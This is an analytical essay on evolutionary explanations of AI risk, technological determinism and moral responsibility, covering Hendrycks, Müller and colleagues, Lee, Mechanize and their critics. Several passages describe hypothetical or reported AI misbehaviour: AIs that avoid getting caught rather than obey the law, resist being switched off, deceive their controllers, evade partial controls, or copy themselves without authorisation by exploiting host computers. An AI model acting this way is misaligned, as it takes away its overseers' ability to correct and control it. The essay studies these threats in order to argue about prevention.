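# Evolutionary accounts of AI risk, technological determinism and responsibility

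## Selection, technological determinism and responsibility: the basic ideas

Evolutionary accounts of AI risk explain the dangers of artificial intelligence by natural selection. On these accounts, the AI systems, firms and working practices that do best under competition are the ones that spread, even if nobody wants the result. Critics object that these explanations make the outcome look like a fact of nature and distract from the companies and governments whose decisions produce it. Defenders answer that they identify pressures that anyone in the same position would face. The dispute is partly about AI and partly about older questions of what selection is, whether technology drives history, and when people can be blamed for giving in to pressure.

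An invented case shows where the two sides disagree. A health insurer uses an AI system that recommends paying or refusing each claim, and an employee reads every refusal before the letter goes out. Two rivals stop reviewing refusals. They now answer claims within minutes and have cut their premiums, and the insurer starts to lose customers to them. Its board looks at the figures and votes to end review as well. Some months later the system refuses several hundred valid claims, and nobody notices until patients have gone without treatment.

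One observer says that competition selected for unreviewed claims handling. Insurers that kept their reviewers shrank, those that dropped them grew, and any other board would have faced the same pressure. This is a selection account, which explains the outcome by the survival and spread of some variants rather than by anyone's intentions. A second observer says that the board decided it, because particular people saw the figures and voted. Schneider's *Technology as “an all-purpose agent of change”* quotes the historian Leo Marx on the idea behind this second view: "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." The two observers may agree on every event and still differ over what explains the outcome and, more fundamentally, who is responsible for it.

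### What selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument for natural selection to three conditions. The members of a population differ from one another (variation). Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential success, which biologists call fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in this success (inheritance). While all three hold, the population will change. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, called this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. Lewontin restated it in 1985, and the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* treats that version as a conditional: if a population meets the conditions, one may expect it to evolve. Whether a given population meets them has to be established by observation.

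The conditions for selection require neither genes nor scarcity. Lewontin remarked that cultural inheritance would serve as well as biological inheritance, so the theory can be applied to software and companies. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still makes up a growing share of the total. Similarly, a practice could spread through an industry by selection while every firm in it prospered. Competitive pressure is the loss of money, market share, security or position that an actor suffers by refusing to do what its rivals do. It is therefore one way selection can work, but not part of the definition of selection.

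In the case of AI the conditions can apply to at least three different populations.

The first consists of AI models. Developers train many versions, which differ in cost, accuracy and behaviour. A new version often starts from the learned parameters of an older one, or trains on its outputs, so traits carry over. Customers and developers then copy some versions widely and retire others.

Firms make up another population. They differ in their policies, and the profitable ones expand. Inheritance is the weak point here, because firms do not have offspring in any ordinary sense. Their routines persist instead, because firms keep them from year to year and departing employees take them to new companies.

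Practices fit the insurer's case best. Ending human review is a practice, and it reproduces whenever another firm copies it, even if no firm goes bankrupt. The insurer's board copied its rivals to avoid going under, so a deliberate choice was one of the steps by which the practice spread. Allan Dafoe, who then led frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, called this kind of foresight "vicarious selection" on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building one plane after another and watching them crash. A board that studies a forecast of lost customers is doing much the same.

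One of Lewontin's biological examples shows how much the second condition depends on circumstances. He described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules copy themselves in a test tube. When the mixture contained a chemical that hinders copying, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. Insurers could similarly lose the advantage of dropping review if a law made them pay heavily for each wrongful refusal.

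The other example shows how much the speed of selection can vary. In evening primroses, pollen of one type fertilizes 2.7 times as many ovules as pollen of another. If nothing opposes such an advantage, the weaker type's share after t generations is roughly p(t) = p(0) × m^(−t), where m is the ratio of success, here 2.7. The weaker type drops to a tenth of its former share in 2.3 generations. With an advantage of only 5 per cent (m = 1.05), the same drop takes about 47 generations. If insurers reconsidered their procedures once a year, it would take a little over two years with the larger advantage and nearly half a century with the smaller one. Both timescales are compatible with the claim that "competition selects for it".

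Selection can also favour a trait at one level and act against it at another. Lewontin cited a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which the mutant particles outcompete the normal ones inside a cell, but organisms that carry only mutant particles die. Unreviewed claims handling might similarly spread from insurer to insurer and still ruin the industry once every insurer had adopted it, if patients stopped trusting insurers. Lewontin was wary of extending selection to units other than the individual, at least as biology stood in 1970, noting that biologists widely accepted such selection with almost no direct evidence. The first observer needs direct evidence too. If every insurer dropped review in the same month because one software supplier had removed the feature, the result would look like selection but have a different cause.

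### The versions of technological determinism

Critics often charge people who talk like the first observer with technological determinism, a family of views on which technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Hardly anyone claims the label. Dafoe, who wrote his thesis on the subject, recalled that the Cornell department where he began his doctorate regarded determinism as a straw man, a view that no serious scholar held. Mody quotes the political scientist Bruce Bimber, who observed in 1994 that the label "can easily be attached to a range of views". Bimber sorted these views into three kinds, which Webster (2017) sets out in *Questioning Technological Determinism through Empirical Research*.

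The boldest is the nomological account, from the Greek word for law. It holds that each technical development leads to the next by fixed laws, whatever the surrounding society, and that social change follows. For the insurer, this would mean that once software can read medical claims, unreviewed refusals will follow in any country under any government. Other writers call this hard determinism and contrast it with soft determinism, which treats technology as one influence alongside economic, political and cultural ones.

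Bimber's second account is about unintended consequences. People may introduce a technology carefully and still cause effects that they did not foresee and cannot control. The wrongly refused claims could be such an effect. This account involves no law of history, and every step may have been a free choice.

Bimber called the third account normative. In this account, technology seems to run by itself because the people in charge have come to judge it only by efficiency or profit. The board's papers, for example, might list the cost of handling each claim but include nothing about patients. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, argues that Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner, two well-known theorists of runaway technology, held a view of this kind, although critics often thought they believed in iron laws. Bimber wanted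 to keep the word "determinism" for the nomological account because it is the only one in which technology does the determining. Webster objects that attitudes to technology affect decisions whatever the true direction of cause and effect, and that a forecast can come true because enough people believe it.

People also use determinism in arguments, to justify a decision by saying that technology left them no choice. Wyatt (2008), in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism*, called this version justificatory. The insurer's chief executive would be using it if she told the reviewers that AI had made their jobs impossible to keep. Webster cites research by Paul Leonardi and Michele Jackson on managers who presented their own decisions as the unavoidable result of technology, which shielded those decisions from dispute. Dotson says such talk "naturalizes" technological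 change, because it describes the result of human decisions as if it were a natural process.

People can also believe this sincerely. Webster questioned 31 technology directors and specialists in Virginia's school districts, and the theme that best connected their answers was "Keep up with technology (or be left behind)". School districts do not lose market share to one another as insurers do, so the sense of having no choice can evidently be strong even where commercial pressure is fairly weak. We cannot tell from interviews in one state how common that is.

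Dafoe's position doesn't exactly match any of these versions, since he holds that military and economic competition, and not technology alone, pushes societies to adopt what technology makes possible. He also offered a reason why the two camps often talk past each other. Scholars who study particular decisions closely tend to find people with ideas and interests, and conclude that technology is what people make of it, a position known as social constructivism. Scholars who study centuries tend to find patterns that no individual seems able to alter. Someone who sat in on the insurer's board meeting would see an argument and a vote, while someone who plotted the share of insurers with human reviewers over ten years would see a falling curve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of how writers imagine AI's future, similarly credits determinist thinking with attention to hard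 physical and technical limits, but faults it for overlooking the individuals and institutions at the points where events could go differently.

### Determined, inevitable, likely, hard to resist

Much of the quarrel turns on four expressions that people use as if they were interchangeable.

An outcome is determined if earlier conditions and the laws that govern them leave only one possibility. A chess program that runs with fixed settings and no randomness will always play the same move in the same position. It still arrives at that move by comparing alternatives, and if the comparison came out differently, it would play a different move. The directors' characters and the figures they saw may have determined the insurer's vote in this sense, but their votes would still have caused the end of review.

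An outcome is inevitable if it will come about whatever the relevant actors choose. *Resisting technological inevitability*, a study of delivery drones, treats determinism as a matter of degree, from hard to soft, and inevitability as absolute, with no room for human influence. If the end of review at the insurer was inevitable, it would have happened even if the board had voted the other way, perhaps because the owners would have replaced the directors. Whether an outcome is inevitable also depends on who counts as a relevant actor. One insurer may be unable to stop an industry-wide change that a regulator could stop.

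Claims that AI is inevitable are common in politics. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, records that William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", because anyone can read the published algorithms. Senator Richard Blumenthal argued that attempts to pause AI were not feasible. Dally's evidence supports only the narrower claim that nobody can withdraw what researchers have already published.

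A likely outcome is one with a high probability, and that probability may depend on what people choose. Dafoe's example is the breakthroughs that made neural networks useful, which became much more likely once computing power was cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment. The first observer could similarly say of the insurer that nine boards out of ten, shown those figures, would have voted to end review, while the tenth would not have.

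Finally, an outcome is hard to resist if people or organisations can refuse it but are worse off for doing so. A family in a spread-out American city can live without a car, but it will lose time and money and be unable to reach some jobs. The insurer that keeps its reviewers loses customers. Its room for choice is the range of options it can take without losing the position from which it acts, and this depends on how much it can lose before it has to close or its directors lose their seats.

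### Responsibility, excuse and justification

"Responsible" has several senses too. The least demanding is causal responsibility, which means having helped bring about a harm. A storm can be causally responsible for a shipwreck. In the insurer's case, the board's vote, the rivals' price cuts and the faulty software were all causally responsible for the harm, but it doesn't follow that anyone is to blame.

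Backward-looking responsibility means being open to blame or legal liability for what one has done. Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, and both go back to Aristotle, who treated acts done under force or through ignorance as special cases. The control condition is that the person could control what she did. The knowledge condition is that she knew, or ought to have known, what she was doing and what might result. Legal liability has its own rules, and a company can have to pay for harm that nobody could have foreseen.

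The control condition depends on whether the insurer's directors could have chosen differently, for example by keeping review for the largest claims or accepting a smaller share of the market for a year. The knowledge condition depends on what they had learned about the system's errors. If the reviewers had been overturning one refusal in twenty and the directors never asked, their ignorance would do little to excuse them. If the nomological account of determinism were true, it would threaten the directors' control. The account based on unintended consequences raises doubts about their knowledge but does not challenge their control.

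Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent or repair a harm, whether or not one is to blame for it. Suppose all the directors resign and a new board takes over. Its members did nothing wrong, but they have a duty to reopen the refused claims and decide whether to bring back the reviewers. A regulator may also have such a duty, since it can set one rule for every insurer.

In his 1956 lecture "A Plea for Excuses", the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished two ways of answering an accusation of wrongdoing. A person who offers a justification accepts that the act was hers but denies that it was wrong, all things considered. A person who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies that she deserves the full blame. For example, a driver who breaks the speed limit to get a dying passenger to hospital has a justification, while one who breaks it because the accelerator jammed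 has an excuse.

The insurer's board might try to justify ending human review by arguing that it did little good. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026), a piece on a local news site, offers some support, reporting that Amazon's top security engineer considers such review broken because people are inconsistent. If that were true of the insurer's reviewers, and the board had checked, ending review might have been a reasonable decision with or without rivals, even though it turned out badly.

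"Our competitors had already done it" is harder to classify. The directors may mean that the company would otherwise have failed and left its policyholders worse off, which is an attempt at justification. Or they may mean that ending review was wrong but few people would have held out, which is an excuse. The plea that someone else would have done it anyway is also an excuse. The new board may leave the system running as it is if the old directors were justified, but if they were only excused, the practice is still wrong and the board has to correct it.

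## What evolutionary accounts of AI say about human choice

The insurer's board changed one practice in one industry. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, extended the same reasoning to AI as a whole in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He retold the argument that year for TIME readers in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023) and, with co-authors, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher published a related warning in 2026. The engineer Edward Lee has argued that technology evolves through people more than people control it. In 2025 the company Mechanize published an essay that uses ideas from evolutionary biology to argue that work will be fully automated whatever anyone chooses.

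All these writers describe people under pressure. They differ over whether anyone can still change the outcome, and over who that would be.

### How Hendrycks gets from competition to loss of control

The argument starts with ordinary delegation. In the TIME essay, a chief executive gives an AI assistant small jobs such as drafting emails. The assistant does them well, so the executive gives it the whole inbox, then access to bank accounts, then open-ended assignments such as designing the next product. At first the executive checks its work, but the checks lapse after months without an error. Firms that restrict their AI fall behind, which gives the executive another reason to hand over more, although nobody in the story sets out to give up control of the company.

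Armies face a harsher version of the same pressure. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine military leaders who believe that automating their weapons carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them, and that holding back carries a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. If automation removes the risk of defeat, leaders who want to minimise expected harm will automate unless they think losing control would be at least 9.9 times as bad as defeat (0.99 ÷ 0.10). Leaders who see the war as a fight for survival may not think so. But the 99 per cent depends on what the enemy does. If a treaty with inspections cut it to 5 per cent, automation would have the lower expected harm only if losing control were less than half as bad as defeat.

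Competition also affects which AI systems spread. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection. Some traits that help a system spread, such as accuracy, are welcome, but others are not. An AI that only avoids getting caught has more options than one that follows the rule "never break the law", so it may earn more for its owner. An AI that a power grid depends on will outlast one that its operators can switch off without disruption.

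Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, by which he means only that they spread the AI's influence at people's expense. An AI that puts someone out of work is selfish in this sense even if it has no concept of a person. This definition covers both ordinary labour-saving software and deliberate deception. Firms buy software that replaces workers, but this is weak evidence that they will end up with software that deceives them.

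*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that careful developers cannot stop the process alone, because others will build less constrained systems and take their customers. It cites two companies as evidence. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise the money to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded staff left and founded Anthropic, which at first concentrated on safety research and later decided it had to sell products too. Both histories fit the argument, but since both companies chose to grow, they don't show what would have happened to a company that chose to stay small.

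In the last step, AI systems take over the work of developing AI, and people have less say in each new generation. Software can also change much faster than animals do, so many generations may pass before anyone notices where AI is heading. Hendrycks expected people to have little control over the shape of AI after the early stages.

The paper's two main premises are that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development and that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. The paper hedges both, and concludes only that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. It treats selection as certain once its conditions hold, but leaves open how strong it will be. That depends on how fast AI systems adapt, how much they vary and how fiercely companies and countries compete. The strength of selection makes a large difference, because weak selection can take many times longer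 than strong selection to produce the same change, as in the pollen example.

### Two voices in the same texts

Readers who conclude from Hendrycks that nobody can do anything can quote him in support. He wrote in TIME that companies that resist handing power to AI "don't stand a chance". One passage in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* begins, "Humans only have nominal influence over AI selection". He and his co-authors grant there that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic sincerely care about safety, but add that these values "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures". The passage describes the companies as succumbing to pressure instead of making decisions, and critics say this kind of writing hides the people in charge.

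An appendix to the 2023 paper considers the objection that developers may be able to choose which AI systems have successors, just as dog breeders choose which dogs have puppies. Hendrycks answered that the people nominally in control usually pick whatever keeps them competitive. He therefore saw little point in separating artificial selection from natural selection, and thought one could describe nearly all industrial AI development as natural. This is his most contestable step on the question of human choice, because it treats any decision driven by competition as natural selection, whether the company would otherwise have gone bankrupt or only earned slightly less.

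Hendrycks is more hopeful near the end of the TIME essay. He worries that natural selection may have more influence over the future than people do, and then writes, "But as of now, we are still in command." He asks governments to regulate AI before something goes wrong and to pay for safety research, which markets give firms little reason to fund.

The paper devotes one part to counteracting selection. Its proposals include better training objectives, tools for inspecting what happens inside a model, an artificial "conscience" that blocks harmful actions, coalitions of AI systems that restrain dangerous ones, and regulation like that of aviation. Hendrycks wrote that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could end the competition and so thwart natural selection. He also criticized technologists who regard a takeover by AI as natural, inevitable or desirable. He replied that evolution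 is not a force for good and that people should try to influence it.

He and his co-authors recommended common safety rules, international agreements with verification and perhaps direct public control of general-purpose AI. Nations could pool their efforts as they do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They also wanted companies to be liable for harms that more careful development could have prevented. That proposal would make no sense if selection had already determined how carefully companies develop AI.

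Their account of the Ford Pinto similarly includes both competitive pressure and legal liability. Ford was losing ground to imported cars and planned to design and build a new model in only 25 months. The Pinto's fuel tank could explode in a rear-end collision, people died, and a jury found the company liable. Hendrycks and his co-authors present competition as a cause of the disaster without suggesting that the jury was wrong. They also devote a separate chapter to failures inside organisations, citing Chernobyl and the space shuttle *Challenger* as disasters that happened under little competitive pressure.

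The two voices contradict each other much less once we consider who is acting and when. One company may be unable to resist competitive pressure to cut corners, but governments can remove the advantage of doing so by imposing the same rule on every company. People may also have considerable influence now and very little later. On this reading, Hendrycks thinks the bad outcome is likely if nothing changes, hard for a single company to resist, and avoidable if governments act together and soon.

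Some sentences still don't fit. The remark about nominal influence is in the present tense and concerns humans in general. Hendrycks also says in TIME that competition between nations works against safety measures, so governments face some of the same pressure as firms. He argues that they could still cooperate because countries have signed treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and because an outside threat can bring rivals together. The second reason is mostly a hope. The treaties are real evidence, although inspectors can count missiles more easily than copies of a program.

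### Who controls the copying

While Hendrycks concentrates on the companies and armies that adopt AI, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, focus on who controls AI's reproduction. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and which systems reproduce, as a farmer does with cattle. In their "ecosystem" scenario, AI systems multiply in an open environment, and human control erodes. They conclude from biology and decades of experiments with digital organisms that cheating, parasitism and deception reliably appear in the ecosystem scenario, even among very simple systems.

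A "major transition" is a change on the scale of single cells combining into animals and plants. Life has gone through only seven or eight in nearly four billion years, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026).

AI may not stay safe even if humans control how it is bred. In a 2026 press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, researchers point out that thousands of years of breeding made farm animals easier to control. Farmers selected for traits such as milk and wool, which do not help an animal escape, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a cleverer system may be better at deceiving the people controlling it. Partial control can also backfire by favouring systems that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The researchers therefore want "absolute and complete" central human control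 over AI reproduction.

Few controls meet that standard. If control has to be perfect, the catastrophe is avoidable in principle but very hard to avoid in practice. The comparison with antibiotics is a little more encouraging, since doctors have saved millions of lives with drugs to which bacteria were slowly becoming resistant, which shows that imperfect control can gain time.

In the release, Steels calls it "inevitable" that AI development will tap into the power of evolution, "eventually, and probably soon". Szathmáry warns that AI may replace or dominate humans "if we fail to act". The researchers thus regard the arrival of evolvable AI as inevitable, but the loss of human control as a possibility that people can still prevent.

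The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that the danger depends on who controls reproduction, a point he also makes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong even while people remain in charge. Breeders of a complex AI system can judge it only by its behaviour, so they may miss a very rare catastrophic failure. The three also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They acknowledged that this ability didn't come from evolution, but argued that it could allow an ecosystem to form.

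Müller and colleagues base their case for acting now on the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that where damage could be serious or irreversible, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They go further, arguing that when the possibilities include the collapse of human society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Both versions of the principle can apply to an unlikely catastrophe, but only if the measures could help. Müller and colleagues offer the Covid-19 pandemic as a parallel. Before it began, scientists already knew the conceivable routes by which a new animal virus could reach humans, and stricter regulation could have constrained those routes.

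It is less clear who should act. The abstract lists ways to restrict replication, treat variants of a model as genetic material and make deception a disadvantage, but a regulator would need to know when to apply these measures. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) said the policy consequence was underspecified and proposed an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine the whole system around a model.

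Some evolutionary work leaves out firms and governments by design. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which each lineage of AI inherits probabilities of acting in line with people's interests or on its own behalf. The researchers chose these assumptions to keep the mathematics manageable, and they concede that the organisations that develop and deploy AI may mediate real selection. Leaving companies out of such a model does not show that they have no choice.

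### Engineers as a source of mutations

Edward Lee gives people a smaller role in shaping technology than Hendrycks does, but he spreads that role among many more people. In *Are We Losing Control?*, Lee looks back on 40 years of writing software and rejects what he calls "digital creationism", the belief that technology results from deliberate, top-down design. He borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain about fishing boats in Brittany. Boatbuilders copy existing boats, and a bad boat sinks before anyone can copy it, so one could say that the sea designs the boats.

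Lee describes software engineers as "agents of mutation" who introduce variations. In his view, the programming languages, libraries and other tools they use shape the result more than their deliberate decisions do. Users and the surrounding culture then determine what succeeds. He suggests that teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did.

Lee thinks that Facebook's users share responsibility with Mark Zuckerberg for distorted elections, and even for the software that made the distortion possible. If users had been happy to pay for social networking, a very different design might have emerged. This example also shows that Lee doesn't regard the outcome as fixed, since users, unlike the sea in the boat analogy, could have preferred something else.

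Lee answers his title question by saying that people are not losing control because "We never had control". He thinks they can only nudge technology, though gentle nudges can redirect even a supertanker. He wants lawmakers to use incentives and penalties to influence how people use technology as well as how companies make and sell it, and he favours educating the public. He expects little from banning particular technologies or teaching ethics to engineers, and fears that breaking up monopolies could speed up technology's mutations.

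Lee's main evidence is that privacy laws have produced small print and pop-up windows but little privacy. This complaint is fair, but it may show only that those laws were weak. He argues that harmful outcomes are hard to avoid and that nobody, including the engineers, can be sure what a given change of course will lead to.

### An essay that welcomes the outcome

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) consider whether their company, Mechanize, should create AI agents that take over entire jobs or tools that help people do them. They call this a false choice because somebody will inevitably create the agents. The "only real choice", in their view, is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. They claim full inevitability, writing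 that civilisation will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now".

In the Mechanize essay, Barnett and colleagues compare technological change to evolution. Vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, separately evolved eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina, an example of what biologists call convergent evolution. Barnett and colleagues think technology converges in the same way, citing inventions that several people made independently and similarities between civilisations that had no contact. They use convergence to argue that there is often only one efficient solution, which every society will find sooner or later. Hendrycks, by contrast, uses selection to explain how competitors can end up with something none of them wanted.

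It then argues that full automation is such a solution. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. It predicts that any country that refuses advanced AI will fall far behind the others, and that although AI will help workers in the short run, systems that replace them will be far more competitive in the long run.

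Evolutionary accounts of AI leave only the timing of a powerful technology open to choice. They accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate it, but not that anyone can forgo it. They recommend hastening it, which would be impossible if its date were already fixed.

The recommendation also depends on full automation being good. Suppose automation is certain to arrive and will make each year better by an amount v. Bringing it forward by d years then gains d × v. If v is negative, this is a loss, so someone who expects harm has as much reason to delay automation as Barnett and colleagues have to hasten it. They do argue that full automation is desirable, pointing to material abundance, medical cures that could extend billions of lives and perhaps an end to chronic pain. But this part of the essay is short and is the least developed part of their case. They assert that the benefits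 will probably far exceed the costs without setting out what the costs are.

The essay asks nothing of governments. It ends with a job advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers."

### Warning people and recruiting them

Hendrycks, like Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize, expects companies that refuse to automate to lose to companies that do. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare the refusers to a clothing firm that keeps its hand looms. The two groups disagree about whether the resulting automation would be good and whether governments could prevent it. Hendrycks credits cooperation between governments with stopping several countries from developing nuclear weapons, while Barnett and colleagues stress how many countries built them anyway.

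Each side takes the view its purpose requires on whether harm from AI is avoidable. A warning is meant to make people act, so it is pointless unless they can prevent or reduce the harm. Forecasters warn of hurricanes, which nobody can stop, only because people can still board up their windows and leave. Steels can call evolvable AI inevitable and still warn about it because he thinks people could control how it reproduces. If Hendrycks's bleakest claims about companies were also true of governments, now and in the future, his recommendations would be useless.

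The belief that full automation is inevitable strengthens the case for helping to build it. An engineer with doubts about replacing workers might prefer to build tools that assist them. But if full automation is coming anyway, those tools are only a stage on the way to it, and refusing to help would at most delay it. The engineer then only has to decide whether to take part, not whether full automation should happen. Mechanize has a commercial interest in engineers accepting this argument, which is a reason to check the evidence for inevitability carefully, though it doesn't make the claim false.

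Critics who say that evolutionary writers treat the outcome as inevitable are therefore right about Mechanize and mostly wrong about Hendrycks, Lee, and Müller and colleagues. But a few of Hendrycks's sentences could appear in the Mechanize essay almost unchanged. A reader who believed that cautious companies can't compete, and who had no faith in governments, might take his warning as a reason to take a job developing AI.

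## The charge that evolutionary language hides the people who decide

Some critics object to evolutionary language itself, whatever the person using it recommends. Rose Eveleth gave an example in a 2019 Vox article. A company called Nestor was using facial recognition to watch students during online business lectures. The software recorded when a student appeared bored, and after the lecture the student got questions about the parts they had missed. Marcel Saucet, the French inventor behind the system, admitted to Eveleth that the students disliked it and felt violated, but said that everybody was doing this and that "we cannot go against natural laws of evolution".

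Critics think Saucet's answer illustrates a wider problem. Different critics supply different parts of the case, which at its strongest runs as follows:

1. People who explain an outcome in evolutionary terms leave out the people who acted.
2. An outcome that nobody seems to have brought about looks like a work of nature.
3. Nobody has to answer for what nature does.
4. The people who really brought the outcome about gain from not having to answer for it.

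If all four premises are true, evolutionary explanations protect the people who make the decisions, and those people have a motive to encourage them.

### Sentences without people

In *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse...*, a 2023 blog post about the silence on capitalism in debates over AI risk, Mark Carrigan, an academic at the University of Manchester, complained that people were missing from an explanation of the race between AI companies. He had watched an interview in which the physicist Max Tegmark attributed the race to "Moloch", the name of a god in the Bible to whom people sacrificed children. In debates about AI, the name stands for competition that drives everyone towards a result nobody wants. Tegmark said that Moloch was "tricking us into doing it" and that people had no choice but to fall for the trick.

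Carrigan thought that by "Moloch" Tegmark mostly meant competition between capitalist firms, but that he sometimes treated it as a real force. Carrigan has since added a note that his thinking may have moved on. Replacing "Moloch" with "capitalism" would direct attention to things we can investigate, such as who owns the companies, what their investors expect and which laws they operate under. It would not tell us who decided anything, because capitalism is not a person either. The substitution works less well for armies, which compete but not for profit.

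Evolutionary writers leave people out in several ways. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* has a passage headed "Fitter technologies are selected, for good and bad", which does not mention who selects them. Another passage discusses AI systems that help people develop more intelligent AI that happens to be harder for humans to understand. Hendrycks and his co-authors count this as selfish behaviour by the AI because it reduces human control, even though people are developing the new system.

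In *Darwin's LLMs*, the blogger bturtel openly shifts the subject from people to selection. Bturtel complains that discussions of AI risk fixate on "what a handful of powerful actors decide", when natural selection is also shaping AI regardless of anyone's intentions. Bturtel's evidence is that developers have downloaded some models millions of times from Hugging Face, a website for sharing them, and have ignored others. But every download is somebody's decision, so bturtel has replaced a handful of powerful people with a very large number of less powerful ones.

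Executives can leave themselves out of accounts of AI without using evolutionary language. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from 2024, one by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Altman summed up years of AI research as "deep learning worked". Barkett points out that this omits the companies that bet on the method and the investors who paid for it. He calls the sentence passive, but grammatically it is active. It omits these people because its subject is a technique, so critics who want to identify them need to look for more than passive verbs.

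Selin Nugen describes a related effect in *Darwin in the machine* (2025). She argues that biological words encourage people to picture AI systems as separate, self-directing organisms. The paper examines evolutionary language in evolutionary computing, in which programmers improve software by varying it and keeping the best versions; in Artificial Life, which imitates living things in software; and in research on existential risk. Nugen asks researchers to think harder about the limits of the comparison and to work with other disciplines against misinformation. Her abstract mentions the "sociopolitical implications" of biological stories but not the interests of companies. She therefore supports the claim that evolutionary language hides the people who make decisions, but leaves it to other critics to argue that anyone profits from this.

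Critics can find many sentences that don't mention who makes the decisions, but fewer whole texts that never do. Hendrycks, for instance, names corporations, governments and militaries throughout his paper. The omission matters most when it hides someone who could have decided differently.

### How an outcome comes to look natural

The historian Leo Marx (2010) showed in *Technology* how people came to regard technology in general as something that acts by itself. In the seventeenth century "a technology" was a field of study or a treatise on the practical arts. Americans started to use the word for machines and techniques collectively only around 1900, and this use did not become popular until the 1930s. Before then they talked about inventions, machinery or "the mechanic arts".

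Marx thinks attitudes changed before the vocabulary did. Benjamin Franklin and Thomas Jefferson celebrated inventions as a means to a more just society. Franklin even refused a patent on his stove because he believed that people who benefit from others' inventions should offer their own freely. In 1847, by contrast, Senator Daniel Webster opened a new section of railway in New Hampshire with a speech that treated the railway as progress in itself. Webster's most influential constituents were factory owners, merchants and financiers. Marx argues that they felt largely relieved of the political duties Franklin's generation had taken on, because they expected machines to make everyone prosperous in the long run. The merchants behind the textile mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, did worry about conditions in their factories, but they thought private charity would meet their obligations.

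Marx objects that the modern word "technology" makes many different things sound like one thing with a will of its own. The Frailest Thing's *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Technology?*, a blog post about his essay, quotes his warning that the word is "peculiarly susceptible to reification". Reification means treating relations between people as if they were an object. A railway includes track and locomotives, but also shareholders, employees and legal rights over land. Saying that the railway transformed a town leaves out the shareholders and employees, and listeners may not notice that any of them had a choice.

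The paper *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* makes the same complaint about today's claims that AI is inevitable, which it says present technology as advancing independently of human activity and interests. Barkett finds an instance in Altman's essay, which lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age and then describes a path to "the Intelligence Age". Barkett argues that a path implies the destination already exists, so anyone who objects to going there looks behind the times. But Altman did write that "human will" helps to pave this path. Amodei also hedged, writing that humanity was heading towards democracy and the rule of law "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Barkett studied only the texts, and grants that his method cannot show how readers took them.

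An outcome does not always look natural just because no one person obviously caused it. Voters complain to their governments about inflation and traffic jams, though no particular person causes either. Evolutionary language probably carries a greater risk than most of making outcomes look natural, because the best-known term in the theory is "natural selection".

Eveleth goes further and calls evolution a terrible metaphor for technology, because evolution works by random mutations, whereas companies hold meetings, run focus groups and file patents. This is a weak objection to a careful selection account. Lewontin's conditions require variants to differ, however the differences arise, so selection can act on planned products as well as accidental ones.

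Eveleth makes a better point when she adds that evolution doesn't spend millions of dollars lobbying Congress. A company that lobbies against a privacy law is trying to change the conditions that determine which products survive. If it succeeds, its products will look well adapted to an environment it helped create. A selection account that treats the law as a fixed background leaves out this influence.

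### Who answers for nature

In *Engineering and Responsibility* (2025), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejects biological metaphors for AI on moral grounds. She argues that the power to engineer a system gives people "a different kind of responsibility" from any they have towards true evolution. Even if building AI affected which genes spread in the human population, she would regard the change as more like engineering than evolution, because people are conscious of what they are doing.

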